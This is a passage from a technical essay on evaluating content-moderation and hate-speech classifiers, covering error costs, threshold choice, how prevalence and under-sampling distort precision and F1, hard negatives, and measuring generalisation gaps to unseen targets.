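| Rule or classifier | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 5 | Cost if λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag | 0 | 16 | 16 | 80 | 320 |
| VisualBERT-COCO | 7 | 14 | 21 | 77 | 287 |
| DISARM (approximate) | 19 | 5 | 24 | 44 | 119 |
| Always flag | 76 | 0 | 76 | 76 | 76 |

When λ is 1, the cost is the number of errors, so ranking classifiers by cost is the same as ranking them by accuracy. Anyone who chooses a classifier by accuracy is therefore assuming that missing an attack and flagging a harmless post are equally bad.

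When errors are weighted by severity, never flagging is the best of these four options until a miss is about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. DISARM is best from there until a miss is about 11 times as bad, and beyond that it is better to flag everything. VisualBERT-COCO, the most accurate of the fifteen, is not the best option at any ratio.

Hu finds that the best model changes with both prevalence and λ, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one miss. Among the six general-purpose language models in the main comparison, OLMo-2-7B performs best when at most 5% of content is harmful and the two errors count equally. It misses 54% of harmful content, but its false positive rate is only 9.8%. Even so, at 5% prevalence it misclassifies about 12% of posts, whereas flagging nothing misclassifies 5%. Using it is better than flagging nothing only if a miss is more than about four times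 as bad as a false alarm. In general, a classifier is better than flagging nothing only when λ is larger than the number of false alarms it raises for each harmful post it catches.

The ratio λ of the loss from a miss to the loss from a false alarm also determines the best threshold, provided that the classifier's scores are accurate probabilities. If a post has probability *p* of being harmful, the expected loss is λ*p* from passing it and 1 − *p* from flagging it. Flagging is therefore better when *p* is above 1/(1 + λ). If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should flag anything with more than a 9% chance of being harmful.

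However, scores are often poor estimates of probability. Hu found that all six language models were overconfident. Adjusting each model's scores with a single number, fitted on separate labelled items, reduced the calibration error (the typical mismatch between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For a test on new targets, that number should also be fitted without any posts about those targets.

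### Setting the threshold before testing on new targets

Developers have no labelled posts about a new target, so a realistic test uses a threshold tuned on validation posts about seen targets, without adjusting it for the new one.

Suppose a developer picks a threshold of 0.60, which catches 80% of attacks on seen targets and flags 5% of harmless posts about them. On unseen targets, the same threshold catches 50% of attacks and flags 3% of harmless posts, because unfamiliar names don't raise the scores the way familiar ones do. A tester who lowers the threshold to 0.45 for the unseen targets might bring the false positive rate back to 5% and recall up to 70%. The tester would then report a 10-point loss of recall, but a platform using the original threshold would lose 30 points.

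The adjusted result is still worth reporting because it helps explain the loss. In this example, it suggests that a better threshold could recover 20 of the 30 lost points, and that the other 10 were lost because the classifier is worse at separating attacks from harmless posts. The main result should come from the unchanged threshold and be reported with the false positive rate on unseen targets. Similarly, when measuring recall at a fixed false positive rate, the tester should choose the threshold that gives that rate on seen targets, then report the false positive rate it produces on unseen ones.

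*How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that accept a classifier's prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise pass the post to a human. For all three classifiers tested, the best threshold was much higher on posts from an unseen source than on posts from a familiar one. A change of source involves more than a change of target, but either way, finding the new best threshold requires labelled examples of the new content.

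*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares each post with stored past cases. Each case has its own threshold for how similar a post must be before the case counts. Lu, Li and colleagues set these thresholds on validation posts, balancing recall on violating posts against false positives on safe ones, before adding the cases to the system, which is the right order. They also give precision and recall on the validation posts in a later stability experiment. Those figures deserve less weight than the results from the separate test set, because the thresholds were set on the validation posts.

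Two other choices act like a threshold and also need to stay fixed. One is the definition of a flag. *SITO* counts a message as flagged only if the service recommends an action such as review or blocking, not if it merely records the message. A looser definition would raise both recall and false alarms. The other is the wording of the prompt when a language model gives the verdict. Hu tested four models on three benchmarks and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". In four of the twelve model-benchmark combinations, the swap changed which kind of error the model mostly made.

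### When wrongful removal is the graver error

Some platforms have good reason to make avoiding false alarms their priority. If a classifier deletes posts automatically, a false alarm can remove legitimate criticism of an election candidate, and a successful appeal may come after the vote. Hu adds that excessive flagging silences users and overwhelms the people who review flagged posts.

Lammerts and colleagues surveyed 160 social media users about a fictional platform's moderation decisions on 40 tweets. Participants objected more strongly when the platform moderated a harmless post than when it failed to detect hate speech. Lammerts and colleagues conclude that users would rather put up with some hate speech than see an innocent person punished. However, the survey recruited social media users in general, and people targeted by hate speech might weigh the two errors differently.

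Their formula turns such a preference into a confidence threshold. If wrongly moderating a post is γ times as bad as correctly moderating one is good, the system should accept a "hateful" verdict only when its confidence is above γ/(γ + 1). The threshold is 75% for γ = 3 and 90% for γ = 9.

On a platform with these priorities, the main measure should be the false positive rate or precision. The false positive rate is better for protecting people who post harmless content, because it gives the chance that a harmless post is flagged. Precision is better for judging removals, because it gives the share that were justified. The tester can set a maximum false positive rate or a minimum precision and reject any classifier that doesn't meet it.

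Recall is still needed to choose among the classifiers that pass, because a rule that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, and a classifier that flags only one unmistakable slur may have perfect precision. Accuracy is no substitute for recall here, since it gives a wrongful removal the same weight as a miss, and such a platform rejects that weighting.

A platform can also use two thresholds, deleting only posts with very high scores and sending those with middling scores to moderators. A false alarm at the lower threshold then takes up a few minutes of a moderator's time instead of removing a user's post, so that threshold can favour recall. This works best when the classifier has low confidence in the verdicts it gets wrong. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of each model's verdicts to human reviewers. The error rate on the remaining half fell to 8.4% for Gemma-2-9B,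 from 17.3% for all its verdicts, but was still 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B. If a classifier passes an attack on a target absent from its training data with high confidence, the post will never reach a moderator.

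## How class imbalance and under-sampling change the results

Papers use "class imbalance" for three separate choices. The mix of harmful and harmless cases in the training data affects the scores a classifier gives. The mix in the test data affects precision and F1 even if the classifier stays the same. The choice of which harmless cases to keep affects the false positive rate.

In Ext-Harm-P, harmful pairs make up a third of the training data, 52% of Test Set A, which has seen targets, and 17% of Test Set C, which has wholly unseen ones. Software chose the harmless training pairs, while people labelled the test pairs. These differences, as well as the new targets, could lower the score on Set C.

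### How the test mix changes precision

Suppose a classifier with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* judges N cases, of which a share π is harmful. It correctly flags *r*πN harmful cases and wrongly flags *f*(1 − π)N harmless ones. Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Adding more harmless cases of the same kind doesn't change recall or the false positive rate, because each is measured within one class. But it adds false alarms, so precision falls.

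ViLBERT, one of the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, had a precision of 0.73 on Set A and 0.21 on Set C. That looks like a loss of 52 points on unfamiliar targets, but the formula attributes most of it to the mix:

| Case | Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, as published | 51.6% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Set A's rates at Set C's prevalence | 17.4% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
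| Set C, as published | 17.4% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Set A's rates at 1% prevalence | 1% | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.025 |

If ViLBERT had handled the unseen targets as well as the seen ones, the change in class mix alone would have lowered its precision from 0.73 to 0.35. The mix therefore accounts for 38 of the 52 points lost. If the rates are changed first, the mix accounts for 36 points, so the order matters little.

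The class mix cannot explain the fall in recall from 0.82 to 0.44. Set C has only 16 harmful pairs, but the drop is large, and a reader who looked only at precision could not separate it from the effect of the mix. Macro-F1 is less sensitive to the mix than precision is. ViLBERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.75 to 0.505. It would have been 0.64 with Set A's rates at Set C's prevalence, so the mix explains a little under half of the loss.

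At 1% prevalence, 10,000 pairs would include 100 harmful ones. ViLBERT would catch 82 of them and raise 3,168 false alarms, so about one flag in 40 would be correct, even on targets in its training data.

The formula also helps check published tables. Sharma and colleagues report that their classifier, DISARM, has a recall of 0.86 on harmful pairs and 0.81 on harmless ones in Set A. Those rates imply a precision of 0.83 and an accuracy of 84%, but the paper reports 0.74 and 78.1%. Averaging over five runs cannot explain the difference in accuracy, because accuracy is a weighted average of the two recalls. At least one of the published figures must be wrong. ViLBERT's figures are consistent with each other, so it is the safer example.

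### Precision measured on one mix and used on another

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula in finance, where official records show which detections were correct. Their detector treated each sudden move in the price of S&P 500 futures as a sign of an economic announcement. On Federal Reserve meeting dates, every candidate was a real announcement, and precision was 100%. On the first Friday of each month, 82% of candidates were real and precision was 91%. On a wider set of business days, only 10.5% were real and precision was 18.3%.

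Averaging the first two results would have given an expected precision of 95.5% on the business days, while the formula predicted 17.7%. That prediction used the recall measured on the business days, which a developer would not have known in advance. Recall varied from 90% on the Federal Reserve dates to about 66% on the business days. The formula corrects for a change in prevalence, but the tester still has to check whether the two rates have changed.

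A test set with no harmless cases cannot measure false alarms, and precision on it is always 100%. *Baszta* (2026), a study of safety classifiers for Polish, uses one such test set and another that is 43.7% harmful. It contrasts its results with published figures from real user traffic, where precision was 11.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 77.7% for Bielik Guard. Classifiers that flag a large share of inputs can get good F1 scores on the test sets and still have very low precision on real traffic. *Baszta* concludes that system rankings from one setting do not carry over to the other.

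*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) shows that classifiers' rankings by F1 can reverse when only prevalence changes. Suppose one classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and another has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. On a balanced test, the first has an F1 of 0.90 and the second 0.75. At 5% prevalence, the first has 0.47 and the second 0.67. Rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, can reverse in the same way. AUROC does not depend on prevalence.

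Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test cases until the mix matches the platform's, because this makes the estimates less reliable. Reducing Set C to 1% prevalence while keeping its 76 harmless pairs would leave less than one harmful pair. It is better to keep enough cases of both kinds to measure the two rates well, then calculate precision for each prevalence of interest.

A small set of harmless cases can also make precision look better than it is. If a classifier flags none of 100 harmless cases, its measured precision is 100% at any prevalence. But the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends to 3.7%. At that rate, with 90% recall and 1% prevalence, precision would be 20%. *SITO* therefore calculates a cautious estimate of precision from the lower confidence limit for recall and the upper limit for the false positive rate.

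*MoMoE* provides an example in which researchers changed the test mix and kept the classifiers fixed. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, combined several small language models to predict which Reddit comments moderators would remove. They trained the models on balanced data, then tested them on communities absent from that data, with violations making up 5% or 10% of comments. These results are for the version built on the Mistral model, with the component models voting:

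| Community | AUROC at 5% | AUROC at 10% | Macro-F1 at 5% | Macro-F1 at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/Overwatch | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| r/hillaryclinton | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

AUROC barely changes as the share of violations rises, but macro-F1 increases. A fixed classifier that caught 85% of violations and flagged 35% of other comments would have macro-F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.56 at these two mixes, the same as the published scores for r/Overwatch. The paper does not give the classifier's actual rates, but this example shows that the change in mix alone could produce the difference.

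At 5% prevalence, a rule that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.487. The system did no better, although it ranked comments on r/Overwatch well. Training on balanced data may partly explain the low scores.

### How under-sampling inflates scores

Developers often discard most of their harmless training examples, because a classifier trained on very few harmful ones may learn to call everything harmless. This raises the classifier's scores above the actual probability that a post is harmful. Suppose 100 posts look alike to a classifier and two are harmful, so each has a 2% chance of being harmful. If the developer discards 98% of harmless posts before training, about two harmful and two harmless ones remain, and the classifier learns to give such posts a score of 0.5.

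Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derive a correction. Let *p* be the true probability that a post is harmful, *s* the classifier's score, and *b* the share of harmless examples kept. Under-sampling divides the number of harmless posts by 1/*b*, so it multiplies the odds of harm by 1/*b*:

s / (1 − s) = p / (b(1 − p))

Solving for *p* gives:

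p = bs / (bs − s + 1)

A classifier trained on one harmful example for every two harmless ones might be used where the ratio is 1 to 99. In that case, *b* is 2/99, or about 0.02, and the corrected probabilities are:

| Score after training at 1 to 2 | Probability of harm at 1 to 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 15% |
| 0.98 | 50% |

A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag posts with as little as a 2% chance of being harmful. That is the right threshold if a miss is about 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If a platform considers a miss ten times as bad, the right threshold is a 9% chance of harm, which corresponds to a score of about 0.83.

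The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it has no effect on AUROC or on recall at a fixed false positive rate. It matters when a platform uses a fixed threshold or treats scores as probabilities.

The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities for the training mix, which is often untrue of neural networks, and the developer discarded harmless examples at random. A developer with labelled posts in their natural proportions can use those to estimate a correction instead. A common method is Platt's scaling, which fits a logistic regression from the classifier's scores to the true labels. *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the limitations of this approach. Neither method guarantees accurate probabilities for a new target, which may be attacked more or less often than the familiar ones.

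Under-sampling can also change which targets count as seen. If a governor appears in three harmless training posts and the developer keeps a random 10% of harmless posts, there is a 73% chance that all three are removed. The governor would then be wholly unseen instead of partly seen. The tester should sort targets into the three groups using the training data that remains after under-sampling.

### Does balanced training help?

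According to *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020), the class balance of the training data should not change the test curves of a probabilistic classifier. In practice, under-sampling leaves less training data, which makes the results more variable. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that under-sampling can still improve how the classifier ranks cases, because it spreads out the scores of those with a low probability of being positive.

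In a simulated task where 5% of cases were positive, theory predicted that balancing the training data would improve the rankings of 89% of test cases. For those cases, balancing raised the correlation between the estimated and true rankings from 0.30 to 0.75. For the rest, it rose only from 0.75 to 0.78. When 25% of cases were positive, the theory predicted a benefit for fewer test cases. Because the benefit depends on the data, a developer has to try both the original and the balanced training data.

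*TWGuard*, a safety classifier for prompts written in Taiwan, was trained both with and without under-sampling of safe prompts. The version without under-sampling was trained on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe. The balanced version used about the same number of unsafe prompts, roughly 1,170, but only 8% of the safe ones. The test set had 133 unsafe prompts and 532 safe ones.

| Training data | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
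|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.18% unsafe | 94.0% | 0.2% | 99.2% | 0.965 |
| Balanced | 96.2% | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.962 |

The classifier caught more attacks and raised more false alarms after balanced training, as would be expected if its scores were inflated. The two versions have almost identical F1 scores, but on a platform where 1% of prompts are unsafe, their detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 83% for the first version and 51% for the balanced one.

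The evidence for that difference is thin, however, because the two false positive rates are based on only one and five false alarms, and their 95% confidence intervals (0.03% to 1.1% and 0.4% to 2.2%) overlap. The balanced version also trained on far fewer safe prompts, and may have raised more false alarms because it had seen less variety. Testing a third version, trained on as much data as the balanced one but with 7.18% of it unsafe, would help separate the effect of class balance from that of having less training data.

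In *Topo Goes Political*, Arun, Velayutham and colleagues (2025) varied the class balance of both the training and test data. They collected 18,462 Reddit posts about Indian politics, of which 2,112 (11.4%) were controversial. The paper gives 12.9%, which is the ratio of controversial to non-controversial posts. The labels come from the balance of upvotes and downvotes and do not measure harm, but class imbalance affects the arithmetic in the same way.

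They trained each model on data balanced by under-sampling, on data balanced by both under-sampling the larger class and over-sampling the smaller one, and on the natural mix. They then tested it on balanced data and on the natural mix. The F1 scores below are for the controversial class, from the system with the best overall results. If its recall and false positive rate were the same in both tests, the two F1 scores are enough to calculate them:

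| Training data | F1, balanced test | F1, natural test | Implied recall | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-sampled | 0.73 | 0.39 | 72% | 26% |
| Under- and over-sampled | 0.74 | 0.45 | 70% | 18% |
| Natural mix | 0.45 | 0.38 | 30% | 4% |

On the balanced test, training on the natural mix looks much worse than under-sampling, but on the natural test the two are almost equal. The implied rates show that the model trained on the natural mix flags few posts, so it misses most controversial ones but raises few false alarms. It does worse on the balanced test because that test penalises misses heavily and false alarms lightly. Much of the difference between the two models might disappear if each had a threshold suited to the natural mix.

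Combining under-sampling with over-sampling gave the best F1 in both tests. This method keeps more of the non-controversial posts than under-sampling alone, which may explain its lower implied false positive rate. However, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 0.39 on the natural test with either method.

Arun and colleagues also propose an "Imbalance Impact Score", which lowers a model's score when its F1 differs between the balanced and natural tests. They treat the difference as a lack of robustness. But F1 falls as the positive class becomes rarer, even if the model's recall and false positive rate stay the same, so part of the penalty comes from the change in prevalence.

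### Which harmless examples to keep

Random under-sampling changes how many harmless examples a classifier sees, but not what kind. Sharma and colleagues instead chose harmless examples by similarity. For each harmful pair, software selected from a list of targets the two names most similar to the words in the meme, excluding names that annotators had marked as harmed.

Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. If a meme attacks one politician, pairing it with a similar name and labelling that pair harmless trains the classifier not to treat hostile text as harmful to everyone it might refer to. This should reduce false positives for people the meme doesn't attack. It could also lower recall, because the classifier may miss harmful pairs that resemble its harmless examples.

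Nobody checked the automatically chosen pairs by hand, so some may be wrongly labelled. For example, a meme that attacks the Republican Party might also attack Republican voters, but the overlap in wording makes "republican voter" a likely choice for a harmless pair. If 5% of the 2,412 harmless pairs were actually harmful, the classifier would have been trained to treat about 121 harmful pairs as harmless, or 9% of all the harmful pairs in its training data. Such errors tend to lower the classifier's scores for real attacks, and therefore its recall.

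The method can also pair a meme with a name that the meme does not refer to. For example, a meme containing the word "party" might be paired with the Green Party, which may help explain that party's many harmless mentions in the data. A classifier could then learn to label a pair harmless when the name has little to do with the meme. That rule would be useless on the test set, where annotators listed only targets that each meme mentions, and a classifier relying on it would wrongly label harmless mentions as harmful.

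These effects work in different directions. Sharma and colleagues' comparisons do not measure them because every classifier was trained on the same kind of harmless pairs. A direct test would train one classifier three times, once with random harmless pairs, once with similar pairs chosen automatically, and once with similar pairs checked by hand. The score correction assumes random selection, so it does not apply to DISARM.

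The choice of harmless posts also affects test results. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 30% of harmless posts that contain insults and 1% of other harmless posts. If half the harmless posts in a test contain insults, the classifier's false positive rate is 15.5%. On a platform where 2% of them do, it is 1.6%. If recall is 80% and 1% of posts are harmful, precision is 5% with the first rate and 34% with the second. The precision formula cannot correct for this difference because the false positive rate is one of its inputs.

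The safe prompts in *TWGuard* were ones that automatic tools had scored as low in toxicity, so its test probably contains few borderline cases. Its false positive rate of 0.2% could be too low for a platform where people discuss sensitive subjects or swear harmlessly. Arun and colleagues also made their task easier by removing 1,783 posts whose votes fell between the ranges they used for controversial and non-controversial posts.

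Real posts contain many natural hard negatives. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) labelled random samples of tweets, of which an average of 0.7% were hateful. Offensive tweets that were not hateful were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country. They made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample scored as most hateful.

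Across the classifiers tested, the area under the precision-recall curve averaged 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on academic datasets. Some of that difference would appear even if the posts were equally difficult, because a random ranking scores about the same as the share of positive examples, which is only 0.7% for the tweets. To measure how much the offensive tweets contributed, a tester would need to compare false positive rates on offensive and neutral posts.

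Wrong labels in a test set distort the measured rates. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, reviews 1,420 of the classifier's apparent errors on an English-language benchmark and judges the benchmark's label wrong in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. If a classifier seemed to catch 900 of 1,000 harmful cases, but 77 of the 100 misses were really harmless, correcting the labels would raise its recall from 90% to 97.5%.

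This correction favours the classifier, because the developers reviewed only cases where it disagreed with the benchmark. Some of the 900 apparent successes could be harmless cases that both the annotators and the classifier labelled harmful. A fair audit would check a random sample of verdicts that matched the benchmark as well as those that didn't, preferably without showing reviewers the classifier's verdicts.

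## Measuring the loss on new targets

A classifier may score badly on unseen targets because it never trained on them, or because the posts about them are harder to judge. The generalisation gap is the part of the loss that comes from the missing training. To measure it, a tester trains the classifier twice, once with posts about the target and once without, and scores both versions on the same test posts.

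### The matched comparison

For a target *t* and any measure M, such as harmful-class recall:

gap(t) = M(trained with t, tested on t) − M(trained without t, tested on t)

The tester sets aside some posts about *t* for testing and puts the rest in the first version's training data. The second version needs posts about other targets in their place, or it might do worse simply because it had fewer examples. If the first version trains on 100 harmful and 200 harmless posts about *t*, the second should get 100 harmful and 200 harmless posts about other targets, which keeps the training size and class mix the same.

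The tester should also use the same rule to set both versions' thresholds, such as flagging 5% of harmless validation posts about other targets. The thresholds may differ, because one version may give higher scores than the other. Training involves chance, so the tester should train each version several times and check that the gap between versions is larger than the variation between runs.

The loss on unseen targets is the difference between the scores of two classifiers on the same posts about those targets, one trained with them and one without. A common shortcut is to compare one classifier's scores on seen and unseen targets, but that difference also reflects how hard each set of posts is to classify. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of attacks on seen targets and 60% on unseen ones. If a version trained on the unseen targets would catch 70% of the attacks on them, leaving those targets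 out of training accounts for 10 of the 25 points. The other 15 points arise because those attacks are harder to catch.

### When the unseen posts are harder

Scores can differ widely between groups even when all of them are in the training data. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*, trained BERT, an older language model, on a dataset covering many groups and measured its accuracy on each:

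| Group | Training posts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian people | 274 | 86% |
| Arabs | 262 | 82% |
| East Asian people | 144 | 74% |
| Women | 1,652 | 73% |
| Gay men | 217 | 43% |
| Black women | 144 | 41% |

If a tester had treated South Asian people as seen and Black women as unseen, the shortcut would have shown a loss of 45 points even though both groups were in the training data. The amount of training data explains only part of the variation, since East Asian people and Black women had 144 posts each but different results. Shah and colleagues suggest that differences in the wording of attacks also matter.

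Zhang and colleagues found a similar spread in Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. Its F1 was 92.8 on posts about Christians and 63.5 on posts about straight people. We cannot call that difference a generalisation gap without knowing which groups were in the classifier's training data.

In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz calculated the loss in two ways. They collected 20,000 English tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports), trained a classifier on each topic and tested it on all five. The "decay ratio" takes the shortcut of comparing one classifier's scores on different topics. The "recovery ratio" is close to a matched comparison. It divides the score of a classifier trained on another topic by the score of one trained on the test topic. Both classifiers were trained on 18,000 tweets and tested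 on the same tweets.

The classifier trained on sports lost an average of 11% by the first method. By the second, it reached about 94% of the scores of the classifiers trained on the test topics, a loss of about 6%. Sports tweets were the easiest to classify, so its score would have fallen on other topics even if it had matched the classifiers trained on them. The first method can also understate the loss. It showed no loss for the classifier trained on politics, which scored higher on sports than on politics, although the classifier trained on sports did slightly better on the same sports tweets.

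### When the training data are unequal

Using the same test posts is not enough if the training sets differ. Ludwig and colleagues trained a small neural network on HateXplain posts about one category of target at a time. These are its macro-F1 scores for three labels (hateful, offensive and normal), before any adaptation to a new category:

| Training posts | Tested on race | Tested on religion | Tested on sexual orientation |
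|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Religion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

On posts about sexual orientation, the classifier trained on race scored 0.50 and the one trained on sexual orientation scored 0.42. The gap is minus 8 points, which, taken literally, would mean that training on a target made a classifier worse at judging posts about it.

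Ludwig and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training data. Their classes range from 170 to 1,424 posts, with race having the most data and sexual orientation the least. They did not publish their selection of posts, so Xi and Singh (2024), in *Tad*, rebuilt it from HateXplain. The new version is not identical, but it gives an idea of the imbalance:

| Category | Hateful | Offensive | Normal | Total |
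|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 2,103 | 917 | 880 | 3,900 |
| Religion | 393 | 248 | 307 | 948 |
| Sexual orientation | 201 | 470 | 422 | 1,093 |

Ethnicity has over three times as many posts as sexual orientation and ten times as many hateful ones. Hateful posts make up 54% of the ethnicity posts and 18% of the sexual orientation posts.

Both differences probably contributed to the reversal. When Ludwig and colleagues enlarged the training data by machine translation, neither classifier's score on sexual orientation changed. When they also trained with equal numbers of examples from each class, the classifier trained on sexual orientation rose from 0.42 to 0.46 and the one trained on race rose from 0.50 to 0.51, which shrank the reversal from 8 points to 5. Translated copies add little new content, so the amount of original data could still explain the remaining gap. A direct test would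 be to retrain on race data cut to the same size and class mix as the sexual orientation data.

Averaging partly corrects for differences in training set size and test difficulty without retraining. For race and sexual orientation, the two classifiers average 0.49 when tested on their own category and 0.43 when tested on each other's. Each training set and each test set appears once in each average, so these differences largely cancel out, leaving a gap of 6 points. Over all three categories, the same calculation gives 0.483 and 0.450, a gap of about 3 points. It assumes that extra training data raise the score equally on every test set, which is only roughly true.

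Xi and Singh found no such reversal with stronger models. They compared classifiers trained on the test category with classifiers trained on the other two. Before they added their own adaptation method, all eight models did worse without the test category, by 2 to 20 points depending on the model and category. For sexual orientation, BERT's score fell from 0.566 to 0.454, and a shortage of training data cannot explain that loss, because the other two categories provided up to five times as many posts.

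But their comparison has other weaknesses. The two versions were tested on different samples of posts. The versions meant to be new to a category were also tuned on labelled posts about it, which probably made the loss look smaller.

The mix of hateful and non-hateful posts may have exaggerated the loss in one of the simpler tests. A logistic regression on word counts scored 0.50 on sexual orientation when trained on that category, but 0.17 when trained on ethnicity. The ethnicity training data was mostly hateful posts, so the classifier trained on it may have applied the hateful label far too often. Labelling every post hateful would score about 0.10.

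### Why two studies found such different losses

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, found large losses on new targets. They used four existing collections to build a dataset for each of ten targeted groups, with 30% hateful posts and 70% harmless ones. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one group at a time and averaged the results of five runs. F1 on hateful posts was often above 70 out of 100 when the training and test groups matched, but below 40 when they did not.

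An F1 below 40 is worse than the 46 a classifier would score on this mix by flagging every post. At 70% precision, an F1 of 40 would mean catching only 28% of the hateful posts.

The loss was smaller between groups in the same demographic category, such as two religious groups. When Yoder and colleagues pooled the groups into categories, classifiers trained on race or religion did especially badly on gender and sexuality. Classifiers trained on race did better on religion, and vice versa, perhaps because attackers often conflate the two, for example by treating "Muslim" and "Arab" as the same thing.

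Three features of the experiment may have made the losses look larger than the true gap:

- The training sets ranged from 1,816 posts for Christians to 27,960 for women. Yoder and colleagues doubt that size mattered much, because classifiers trained on small groups still did well on related ones. That is a reasonable argument, but they did not repeat the test with equal sizes.
- They duplicated some hateful posts to fill out the smaller groups. If they did so before dividing the data into training and test sets, as their description suggests, some test posts for the matching group were copies of training posts.
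- Their harmless posts either had no target label or were about the same group as the hateful ones. If many named no group, a classifier could do well on its own group by treating the group's name as a sign of hate. That rule would fail on any other group.

Toraman and colleagues' results seem to contradict these findings. In English, their classifiers reached an average of 96% of the score of a classifier trained on the test topic, and in Turkish, 92%.

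The choice of measure is a more likely explanation for the difference. Toraman and colleagues used weighted F1 over three classes, and 66% of their English tweets were normal while only 7% were hateful. A rule that labelled every tweet normal would reach 64% of the matched score on average, and 75% on race. If a classifier's F1 on hateful tweets fell from 0.50 to 0.25 and nothing else changed, it would still reach about 98% of its matched score. In Turkish, where 28% of tweets were hateful, the average loss was twice as large as in English, though the language and model also differed. Training on several sources does not explain the difference, because Toraman and colleagues trained each classifier on a single topic, while Yoder and colleagues combined four collections.

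The harmless examples differed as well. Toraman and colleagues used the same keywords to collect hateful and normal tweets, so a word such as "Muslim" or "gay" was a weaker clue to the label. Their topics also overlap. A tweet about women's sports could attack women, for example, so leaving out a topic doesn't remove every example of its targets from the training data. Reporting F1 on hateful tweets alone for every pair of topics would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

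Bourgeade and colleagues provide a more direct test of combining sources. They trained classifiers on a mixture of collections about gender, a mixture about race, or both. These are the macro-F1 scores for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT:

| Test collection | Trained on gender | Trained on race | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny (Evalita) | 86.3 | 35.9 | 86.9 |
| Racism (Waseem) | 46.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 |

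A rule that never flags anything would score about 36 on the first test and 46 on the second. Without the test topic in its training data, the classifier apparently caught almost nothing, even though the gender mixture combined four collections. Once the training data included the test topic, adding the other topic helped only slightly. Different labelling rules may explain some of the failure, but combining several collections did not prevent it.

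Training on two topics sometimes helped with groups that neither topic directly covered. Bourgeade and colleagues tested a classifier based on T5, another language model, on 87 implicitly hateful tweets about LGBTQIA people. It caught 3 after training on gender, 11 after training on race and 19 after training on both. But for tweets about Black people, adding gender data to the race data lowered the share caught from 35% to 23%. All these tweets were hateful, so the test doesn't show how many harmless ones each version would have flagged.

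### Which parts of a classifier fail

Sharma and colleagues developed DISARM, a meme classifier that combines several components, and tested some of them separately. One component looks up a vector, a list of 300 numbers, for each target's name. It learns these numbers during training and combines them with background text found by a web search. Another uses BERT to process the meme's text together with the target's name. A third encodes the image.

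Test Set A has seen targets, Set B has targets not seen as harmful, and Set C has wholly unseen ones. Each cell gives harmful-class recall followed by the false positive rate:

| Component | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector and background | 0.71 / 0.22 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.07 |
| Meme text and name | 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.41 / 0.28 | 0.56 / 0.32 |
| Image | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.13 |
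| Full classifier | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.24 |

The vector component caught 71% of the attacks on familiar targets, but only two of 27 in Set B and one of 16 in Set C. On those two sets, it flagged harmful and harmless pairs at about the same rate, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The component can learn from training that memes often attack Joe Biden, but it can't learn anything about a name that never appears in the training data. Two-thirds of the training pairs were harmless, so the component probably labels a pair "harmless" when it has no other information.

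The text component lost less. It can recognise an insult whoever the target is, and BERT learned about many names in pretraining. In Set C it caught nine of the 16 attacks, although it also flagged about a third of the harmless pairs.

An untrained name vector cannot fully explain the loss, because recall also collapsed for the image component, which has no name vector. That component may have learned to recognise familiar faces or meme templates, or the memes in Sets B and C may be harder. The three sets contain different pairs, so comparing recall across them is a version of the shortcut. To measure the gap for each component, Sharma and colleagues would have to retrain it with and without the same targets.

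### Why a partly seen target can be hardest

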